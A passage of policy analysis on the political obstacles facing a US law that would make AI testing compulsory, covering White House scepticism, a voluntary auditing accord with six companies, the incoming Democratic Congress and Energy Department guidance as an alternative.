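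Such a law faces political obstacles. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in June 2026 that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements for AI companies. The administration has instead pursued agreements such as its accord with six large companies, which agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) find it unclear how they will approach AI. The president could still veto a bill that made testing compulsory. Guidance from the Energy Department would not need a vote or the president's signature, and it would help the small developers and outside testers whom the two bills largely leave out.
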